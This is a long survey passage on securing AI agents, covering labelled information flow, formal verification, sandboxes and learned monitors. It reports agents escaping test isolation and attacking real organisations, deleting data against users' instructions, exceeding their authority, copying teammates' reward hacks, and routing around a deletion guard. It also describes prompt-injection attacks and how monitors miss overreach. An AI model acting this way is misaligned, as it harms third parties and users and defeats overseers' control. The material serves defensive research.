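A blocked action need not end a task, because the harness can ask the user to approve it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many approvals an agent needs. Its system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies, so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. The results below are from AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

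| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary planner with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, while their completion rates were similar, at 73.2% and 75.7%.

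Part of the saving comes from letting users *endorse* data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but one mistaken endorsement lets all ten through. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in harmless tasks and assumed that people would stop every attack, so their figures provide no evidence about how well people would judge an agent's requests.

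Proofs have also become stronger. Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and the proof has been checked in Lean. This means that if two inputs look alike to an observer, the visible outputs must have the same probabilities, apart from differences due to runs that do not finish. For example, if 2% of runs fail to finish with one secret and 4% with another, then half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all visible outputs is at most 3%, the average of the two failure rates.

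An agent written in LLMbda completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks do not contradict the theorem, because it covers only flows that the labels and policies forbid.

Some liveness properties can be checked before an agent starts if its plan is written in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into finite state machines and use a model checker, a program that examines every path, to test rules such as "every open incident ticket is eventually closed". The same method could establish that a plan follows every payment with a confirmation, which no gate can enforce transparently. The method may reject safe plans because it assumes a loop could stop after any number of rounds. The guarantee assumes the plan runs to the end, so a payment could go unconfirmed if the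 mail server fails partway through.

When agents call other agents, the system as a whole can lose the guarantee even if each agent has it individually. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent put text from a database into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the whole message as the user's request. Instructions hidden in the database text then made the second agent email job applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers' remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels. None of the 4,745 attacks in their AgentDojo-based test succeeded against it, but on AssetOpsBench, agents scored an average of 3.2 points lower with this remedy than with CaMeL in each agent.

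The performance loss is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planner that cannot look at the screen has to anticipate pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar pages. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that plans written this way needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

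*Sightline* (2026) presents a method for reducing the spread of labels. It estimates which inputs influenced an output, so that the harness can drop the labels of the other inputs. Of eight methods tested on AgentDojo, it removed the largest share of surplus labels, and the second-best removed 38.3%. No attack got past an integrity policy in this test. But the estimates come from a fitted model, so a guarantee that uses these labels depends on the model being right.

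Stronger models have reduced the security gain that these benchmarks can show. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test without CaMeL. They warn against treating this as immunity, because attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. Structural protection is most useful against such attackers. Developers can already try it in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents that includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) presents FIDES as an alternative to defensive prompts and hand-written lists of permitted actions.

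### What can still get through

Untrusted text can influence which branch of a plan an agent follows. If the plan is to pay an overdue invoice today and schedule any other for the end of the month, the email containing the invoice determines the payment date without adding a step. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content on a web page could steer an agent into a harmful branch, such as clicking a malicious advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Policies on single actions help little because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Cross-checks with the page's code or a second model can catch some of these attacks, but they provide no guarantee.

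An observer may also learn something from how long an agent takes. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network messages from their model. In LLMbda, a secret may affect whether a run finishes.

Every guarantee of this kind depends on correct labels. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. If a harness trusts all mail from colleagues, an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can send instructions that the harness will trust. Costa et al. suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no hidden instructions in it. That would allow useful work that the system would otherwise block, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

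Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. In 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks, the right actions or answer depend on what the tools return. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design. The developer can accept that some tasks will go unfinished, ask a person to endorse the file, or loosen the policy.

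Labels also do not show whether a statement is true. A hidden instruction can make a quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent then sends to the person the user named. A plumber on the list of saved payees can bill for a repair that never took place, and the rule about payees would still allow the payment.

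## What a proof assumes and how the assumptions fail

A proof that an agent's harness enforces a rule rests on assumptions, and the agent can break the rule if one of them is false. If the harness does not implement the stated policy, the verifier rejects the proof and the developer finds out before deployment. Moon and Varshney point to two failures that the verifier cannot detect: an effect that bypasses the harness, and a policy that differs from what people wanted. The verifier may also have bugs. A proof of a rule about what happens in the world, such as a ban on collisions, also assumes that its description of the world is accurate.

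### An open path to the internet

Complete mediation can fail without any software fault. For example, the payments assistant could email the user's bookkeeper and ask them to send Dana 600 dollars. If the bookkeeper pays, the payment does not go through the gate on `transfer`, so the running total does not include it.

In a more serious failure, Anthropic's Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026. In each test, a model had to find hidden text on another machine in what should have been a closed network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. An earlier account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our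 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. | It recognised that the company was real and continued. |
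| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. | It repeatedly stated that the environment was a simulation. |
| An internal research model | It broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. | It stopped when it concluded that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth. |

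Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Everyone involved assumed the isolation was a structural constraint. Without it, the outcome depended on each model's judgement. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same task.

Nobody had proved anything about these environments, but a proof about the test software would not have helped, because the fault was in the surrounding network settings. Isolation can also fail when the settings are right. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a closed test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test of complete mediation must therefore cover both routes that someone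 left open and routes that a capable agent could open itself.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to do the following:

- verify the isolation before every evaluation;
- have the model look for a way out beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox;
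- confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it has none;
- monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

These checks cover only the routes that someone tries and the settings in force at the time, so testers have to repeat them when the environment changes. Searching old records also helps, but it can miss incidents too. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the transcripts containing the Opus 4.6 incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

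### Correct proofs of the wrong property

The payments assistant's cap allows 500 dollars a day to each recipient, so the assistant could send a hundred recipients a total of 50,000 dollars in one day. A proof that the harness enforces the cap is still correct, but the user might have expected the cap to prevent such a loss.

A solver can reveal this gap if the developer thinks to check whether the rules permit a daily total above 5,000 dollars. It could return an example in which eleven recipients each get 500 dollars, and the developer could then add a cap on the total.

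A specification can also contain a sensible condition that never applies to anything. Moon and Varshney found this when they had language models write specifications for PocketFlow, the small agent framework that they verified. The models worked from a template with fields for recording certain effects, but one of the two test workflows had effects that the template did not name. When the model could see the workflow's code, it noticed the mismatch and left a field unused. If the field were the list of files read, the safety condition would be

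for every path p in the list, p is inside the permitted folder.

An empty list satisfies this condition, so if the harness never adds anything to the list, the condition is true in every state, whatever the agent does. When the model had no access to the code, it recorded the workflow's own effects under the template's names, and the condition applied to them.

The specification with the unused field passed three checks. The first tested whether it was valid Dafny code. For the second, the researchers removed almost all of the proof's content, and for the third, they inserted a plausible error into the proof. Verification had to fail in both cases. These changes tested the part of the proof about how the framework runs, but not whether each safety condition applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every condition applies to something in at least one state the system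 can reach. A developer could approximate this by having the verifier try to prove that the list is always empty, which would mean the condition protects nothing.

Another kind of specification is accurate but covers only one way of using the software. OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, had an AI agent prove that test programs for open-source libraries never crash. It covered 239 test programs across 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) objects that each proof covers only the sequence of calls in its test program. Its example is a small library that reads data in pieces, with a test program that reads once. The proof that this program never crashes is correct for every input up to 64 megabytes. But if another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the library reads 16 bytes past the end.

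Lim and colleagues instead write test programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, so that a proof would cover every well-behaved user of that library. They released such programs for 29 libraries. The proofs are harder because they must cover sequences of any length, and the researchers offer them as open problems.

### Solvers, certificates and checkers

Mathematical tools can give wrong answers too. When a solver finds a request that a policy allows but should forbid, anyone can check that request. If the solver reports that no such request exists, there is nothing to check unless it also supplies a *certificate*, a list of reasoning steps that a simpler program can check.

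Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two unknowns, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false, so x must be true. If x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false, so no values satisfy all four conditions. A checker can follow these steps without having to search for them, so it can be small enough to verify.

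Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, built a set of such checkers with AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs. The system accepts a solver's answer only if a verified checker accepts the certificate. Most types of certificate have two checkers, written by separate agents.

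One checker in each pair comes from Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every theorem. The other is a faster Rust program that the agents verified with a tool called Verus. But Verus relies on answers from Z3, one of the solvers that the project set out not to trust. Philipp therefore collected every query that Verus had sent to Z3 while verifying the three fast checkers and 17 example packages. Verified checkers certified Z3's answers to all 3,726 queries. The Isabelle versions do not depend on Z3, so this isn't circular. The certification took about as long as the original verification.

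The result shows that a project can stop relying on a large solver with a modest increase in computing time, but not how often this would work elsewhere. The three checkers account for 3,533 of the queries, and Philipp notes that the certificate format was designed for this code.

After review, a specification is *frozen*, meaning that software blocks the agents that write the code from changing it. Each program also has a *trust manifest*, which lists what must still be trusted: every component that the proof does not cover and every step that a proof skips. Another tool reports an error if the skipped steps in the code differ from those in the manifest.

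The person had about 5,100 lines of specification to review, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. But the trusted base also includes up to 9,800 lines of code that no human reviewed, such as programs that read input files, print results and enforce the process. Philipp relies on tests and second implementations for much of this code. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so they may miss the same errors, especially when they review specifications.

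A published list of assumptions helps readers judge what "verified" means. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions on the user's own computer. Zhang calls PunkGo's core a "verified kernel" but lists the correctness of the core's code among the assumptions. Zhang supports PunkGo's five invariants with proof sketches and tests, and leaves a machine-checked proof to future work. The guarantee also doesn't hold against anyone with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the record.

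### Defects in the tools and leaks around them

Philipp's tests of widely used software found three proof checkers that accepted false proofs and five solvers that reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. One of the solvers, Z3, answered that no subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} contains 0 and has four members in its union with itself, but B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets both conditions. This error affects only problems about finite sets, and the queries from Verus do not use finite sets. The checkers would in any case reject a certificate for a false answer.

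Another solver, Sundance, produced a valid proof for the wrong problem because it had kept a condition that had been withdrawn from the input. A proof therefore has to match the original problem as well as be logically valid. Philipp reported defects in five tools to their maintainers on November 18, 2026, and some fixes arrived within three days.

Philipp also planted defects to test whether the project itself would accept a false result. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the software that enforced the process had six leaks.

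| Leak | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The guard on frozen specifications covered only some ways of changing a file. | An agent could alter a specification after review. |
| The scan for skipped proof steps omitted some of the code. | A program that violated its specification could pass. |
| The same scan missed a skipped step if its text was laid out unusually. | A program that violated its specification could pass. |
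| Nothing looked for tests that test nothing. | All seven of the planted empty tests passed. |
| Nothing required a check of how Verus turns programs into solver queries. | Agents ran the check only because they had instructions to, and it had not covered one of the three checkers. |
| The proof did not cover the code that prints the result. | A checker could reject a proof and still print "verified". |

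The check on Verus was in effect a behavioural constraint inside a project built on formal proof. Philipp has since made it compulsory and closed the other leaks, and the revised tools stopped all the planted defects. But the fixes were designed for those defects, so others may remain. The enforcement tools also run under the same user account as the agents, and Philipp says they would not stop an agent that deliberately disabled them.

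An agent can also get around a guard without intending harm. During the project, a guard stopped the coordinating agent from deleting leftover work. The agent had a legitimate reason to delete it and tried another command that the guard did not cover, but a separate permission classifier blocked it. Complete mediation therefore matters for the tools that produce a proof as well as for the finished harness.

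Planting defects is a good way to test such tools because it reveals errors that ordinary tests miss. Philipp made small random changes to verified code, and 396 of the 492 versions that compiled failed verification. Many of the rest were harmless, such as those that only made a checker reject more certificates. But some changed the printed result, so Philipp extended the proofs closer to the point where the program prints it. The specification of how Verus's intermediate language behaves failed four of its six independent reviews, although the project's own check had reported complete success each time.

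### Actions and outcomes

The guarantees for the payments assistant are about its actions. A gate can limit payments to the plumber but cannot ensure that the plumber repairs the sink. A proof about outcomes needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to actions.

A *shield* is a gate for a trained controller. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield can also work during training, when trial and error might cause damage. The shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

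Suppose a trained model drives a cart around a warehouse. Ignoring reaction time, a cart that travels at v metres per second and brakes at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The shield maintains the invariant

distance to the nearest obstacle ≥ v²/(2b)

and brakes whenever the model's next action would break it. A payment gate can simply refuse an action, because nothing happens if the money stays where it is. A moving cart keeps moving, so the shield must intervene while braking can still prevent a collision.

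If the shield assumes b = 2, a cart at 4 metres per second needs 4 metres to stop. On a wet floor, b might be only 1, and the cart would need 8 metres. It would then hit an obstacle 5 metres away even though the shield worked as proved. It would also crash on a dry floor if the sensor reported 5 metres when the true distance was 3.

The developer can test these assumptions by measuring braking on different floors and comparing sensor readings with known distances. In use, the system can compare each stop with the predicted one and slow the cart if they differ. The developer could also design the shield to always use b = 1. The guarantee would then cover both floors, but the cart would have to drive more slowly or keep farther from obstacles.

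Marra and colleagues suggest probabilistic guarantees where perception is uncertain, and they warn that looking further ahead can make the computation much more expensive.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this approach to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that paper, had argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One of their examples was a DNA synthesis machine proven unable to produce harmful DNA.

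Supporters of formal guarantees argue that tests cannot cover every situation a powerful system will meet, and that society already demands stronger evidence for aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bars the sale of drugs without them. He describes a method that extracted a trained network's procedure for adding numbers, turned it into ordinary code and proved that the code works for all numbers. The example is encouraging, but addition is a mathematical task that needs no world model.

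The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). It makes five objections:

- *Proofs are about symbols.* Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain programming errors but did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.
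- *The most serious threats are too complex to model.* To predict whether a new virus is harmful, Dickson argues, one would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- *The data are missing.* A simulation also needs the body's starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
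- *AI will help too late.* It can speed up proofs, but the harder work is building models, and many thousands of human experts have already spent decades on that.
- *People cannot easily check that a proof applies.* A buyer can verify the reasoning about a machine but cannot readily confirm that the machine on the table matches the one in the proof.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology, where scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. He favours using AI to produce verified software but does not consider this a substitute for AI safety work.

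A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposals require something narrower, because a machine could be provably unable to make certain pathogens without predicting the effects of every possible DNA sequence. This is fair, and it replaces a rule about outcomes with a rule about actions. The machine could reject sequences on a list, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that the list omits.

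Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model of the world, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She calls a model that includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more, a *sound overapproximation*. The shield that always assumes weak brakes is a simple example. Such a model does not need complete data about the starting state. A guarantee could also bound a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a part overheats, or cover only a short period before the next check.

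Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the running system with the model's predictions and hand control to a more cautious backup if they differ. In one design, the advanced controller runs only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. A commenter on Ammann's post objects that the monitor would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. That objection seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But the monitor helps only if it detects the error while the backup can still prevent harm.

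The more important disagreement is over whether such models can be both sound and informative, a claim the same commenter calls "risible". A sound model always exists, since one can assume that anything might happen, but a system relying on that model would have to rule out almost every useful action. Engineers can measure the brakes on a warehouse cart and find limits that are both safe and practical. Nobody has shown how to do this for a new virus or a piece of political misinformation. Dickson's argument is therefore strong against broad promises to prevent harm, but it has little force against guarantees for machines whose behaviour engineers can bound, or against a cap on payments, which needs accurate records but no theory of how people respond.

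Progress since 2024 supports part of each side's case. AI agents now write long machine-checked proofs, as supporters had hoped. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and Philipp now sees the specification as the main difficulty, as do Lim and colleagues.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, to put these ideas into practice. In late 2025, ARIA moved the programme away from its planned work on machine learning and expanded the part that builds tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes tools that the agency intends to develop into open infrastructure, and a shift towards applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* lists balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as possible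 uses, but these are still aims. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, which suit formal methods better than biology does because engineers design programs and circuits to follow exact rules.

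## Instructions, training and learned monitors

Many rules cannot be stated precisely enough for code to check, so developers have to rely on instructions, training and monitors. Developers also leave many rules that code could check to the model, because adding a sentence to a prompt is easier than writing a check. Researchers and companies have measured how often agents break such rules and how many violations monitors miss.

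### The same rules in a prompt and in code

Hong and colleagues tested what coded checks add to instructions, using the airline, in-car and medical policies from their count of enforceable rules. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. In one condition, the prompt was the only protection. In the other, code also rejected any tool call that broke a rule the code could check. Another language model played the user. The test used 50 airline tasks, 100 in-car tasks and 300 medical tasks, plus 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to make the agent break a rule.

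To count violations in the prompt-only condition, the researchers ran the same checks but only recorded each breach and let the action go ahead.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
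| Medical, eight narrow tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, two generic tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical with hostile users, narrow tools | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Medical with hostile users, generic tools | GPT-5 | 78% | Not measured | Not measured |

The coded medical checks used the narrow tools, so both ordinary medical rows have the same final figure.

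With the checks switched on, no task contained a violation of an enforceable rule. This follows from the design, because the same code defines violations and rejects them. Any flaw in a check therefore also affects the violation count. For example, the airline check relies on a customer ID supplied by the model without verifying it. The count also excludes the quarter of requirements that code could not enforce.

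Measured task completion rose in every comparison, but only the gains for the in-car assistant and the medical agent with narrow tools were statistically significant. GPT-5's gain on the airline tasks was one extra task out of 50. The experiment is good evidence that the checks did little harm to the agents' work, but weaker evidence that they generally improve it. Based on the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a rejected call returned a message naming the broken rule, so the agent could look for a permitted way to finish instead of ending with the wrong result.

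The prompt-only violation rates are somewhat uncertain. Some checks needed information that the original tools did not collect, so the researchers paused the agent, asked it to repeat the call with the extra information and resumed the original run. They counted the task as a violation if the agent could not supply it. They could not classify 10% of GPT-5's airline tasks, so its true airline violation rate could be as high as 30%.

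Better models clearly help, since GPT-5 broke the airline rules less than half as often as GPT-4o. Both are now well behind the best models, which may do much better on these tasks. But newer agents still exceed the authority users give them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested 24 combinations of model and harness in 6,864 runs, counting any unauthorized action, even if it did no damage. Agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% of runs with planted malicious instructions, so stopping attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

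### Instructions that agents lost

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the harness seems to have dropped the instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's context. The agent began deleting messages and continued after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it.

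When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is only weak evidence against the explanation that the instruction was lost, because a model may simply agree with what a question implies. Either way, an email connection without permission to delete would have enforced the rule in code.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams et al., 2026) reports a similar failure, drawing on interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents, held between February and May 2026. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of context space, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The account is anonymous and second-hand, and doesn't date the incident. Another interviewee described an agent that spent nearly an hour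 getting around a restriction on broadcasting messages. That restriction may well have been in code, which would make it a flawed structural constraint.

A person who notices such a failure may have no time to act. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing high-risk rules outside the prompt, through limited access, sandboxes, checks on tool calls and explicit human authorisation. In their follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, about 81% of those who rated this practice considered it effective. Some interviewees, however, said their teams avoided safeguards that might slow an agent down.

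### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

An agent that follows a rule when tested alone may break it around other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

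When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The wording of the prompt also mattered, even when the rule itself stayed the same. When a sentence in the prompt told agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, although they had seen nobody else do so. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

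Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Blocking an action but leaving the attempt where other agents can read it may therefore spread the method. Warnings helped more, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

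Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Another explanation is that agents learn a method from the record, since every honest solution failed and the cheat was the only working example. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted, which supports the first explanation, but many also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

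The size of the effect depends on the model. About 80% of the 20,111 agents used gpt-5.6-luna. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no cheat, and 86% did after seeing one accepted cheat. For gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training can evidently produce a model that resists this pressure, at least on these problems.

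The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Despite these limits, a violation rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a team.

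### How Claude Code reviews actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a learned monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that ordinary code first allows actions that need no review, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier then reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

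Anthropic hid tool results from the classifier. It also hid the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong justification could not sway the classifier. Showing the classifier both made it worse at catching overreach. Hiding the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested. A separate detector scans tool results for hostile instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

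The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it re-examines the same material in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses.

| Version | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
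|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted what the user had said too broadly. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's prompt, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

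In August 2026, Anthropic reported a further test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether code was about to go to a public or private destination. Apollo then tested the new version on both the shared attacks and attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

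Auto mode now also has "hard deny" rules for actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the company. These rules are still behavioural constraints when they depend on the classifier recognising that an action falls under them.

### Why each error rate covers only its own test

The rates of 17%, 5.7% and 7% come from different sets of violations, so the difference between 17% and 7% does not measure improvement. The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% if the cases were a random sample. The set includes only cases where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. It therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

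The false-block rate reflects the work of Anthropic's employees. A hospital or bank will have different systems and habits, so the classifier may block actions that are routine there. Researchers generated the data leaks and Apollo's attacks on purpose, so it is unclear how closely they resemble what an agent would do unprompted. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

Ray found that Llama Guard 3, a monitor built by Meta, caught 85% of violations in a small set of tool calls but only 54% of the malicious goals in AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked about 10% of permitted requests in each test set. Meta trained it to detect harmful text, which many forbidden actions don't contain.

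A model provider's update can also change miss rates. Several of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed had seen such an update alter their agent's behaviour, although they had changed none of their own code or prompts. A miss rate measured before the update may no longer apply, because the new model makes different mistakes.

### Misses, false blocks and long tasks

A monitor typically gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any given information and acceptable miss rate, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate. The rule that achieves it compares how likely the information would be if the action were a violation with how likely it would be if the action were permitted. No prompt or combination of models can do better with the same information.

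Giving a monitor more information can improve the best achievable rule, but only a capable monitor will benefit. Ray made 123 pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A monitor that sees only the action cannot distinguish the two cases. When Ray also showed monitors the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised action as riskier in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 56%, barely better than chance.

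Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier to protect against hostile text, accepting that the classifier then has less information. It cannot check, for example, whether the agent found a job number in a database or invented it.

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose each of H proposed actions is a violation with probability q, and the monitor misses a violation with probability β. If steps are independent and blocking does not affect later proposals, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

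R = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

This example uses an illustrative q of 0.01, meaning that one proposal in a hundred is a violation, and β = 0.07, the rate from Apollo's test.

| Proposed actions in the task | Probability that a violation gets through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The monitor still reduces the expected number of executed violations over 1,000 actions from 10 to 0.7. But to bring R down to 5% for a task of this length, it would need a miss rate of about 0.5%. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would also stop about four permitted actions per task, which is tolerable if the agent can find another way to proceed.

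The formula assumes independence. If violations cluster, a few tasks contain most of the misses, and any one task is less likely to contain a miss than the formula gives. Without the assumption, the average rates establish only that the probability of a miss in a task is at most Hqβ, or 70% in this example.

### Calibration with labelled violations

Ray's method calibrates a monitor on known violations and allows a miss rate of δ/H per step, where δ is the acceptable risk for a whole task and H is the number of steps. For a risk of 5% over 100 steps, the allowed miss rate is 0.0005, or one miss in 2,000 violations.

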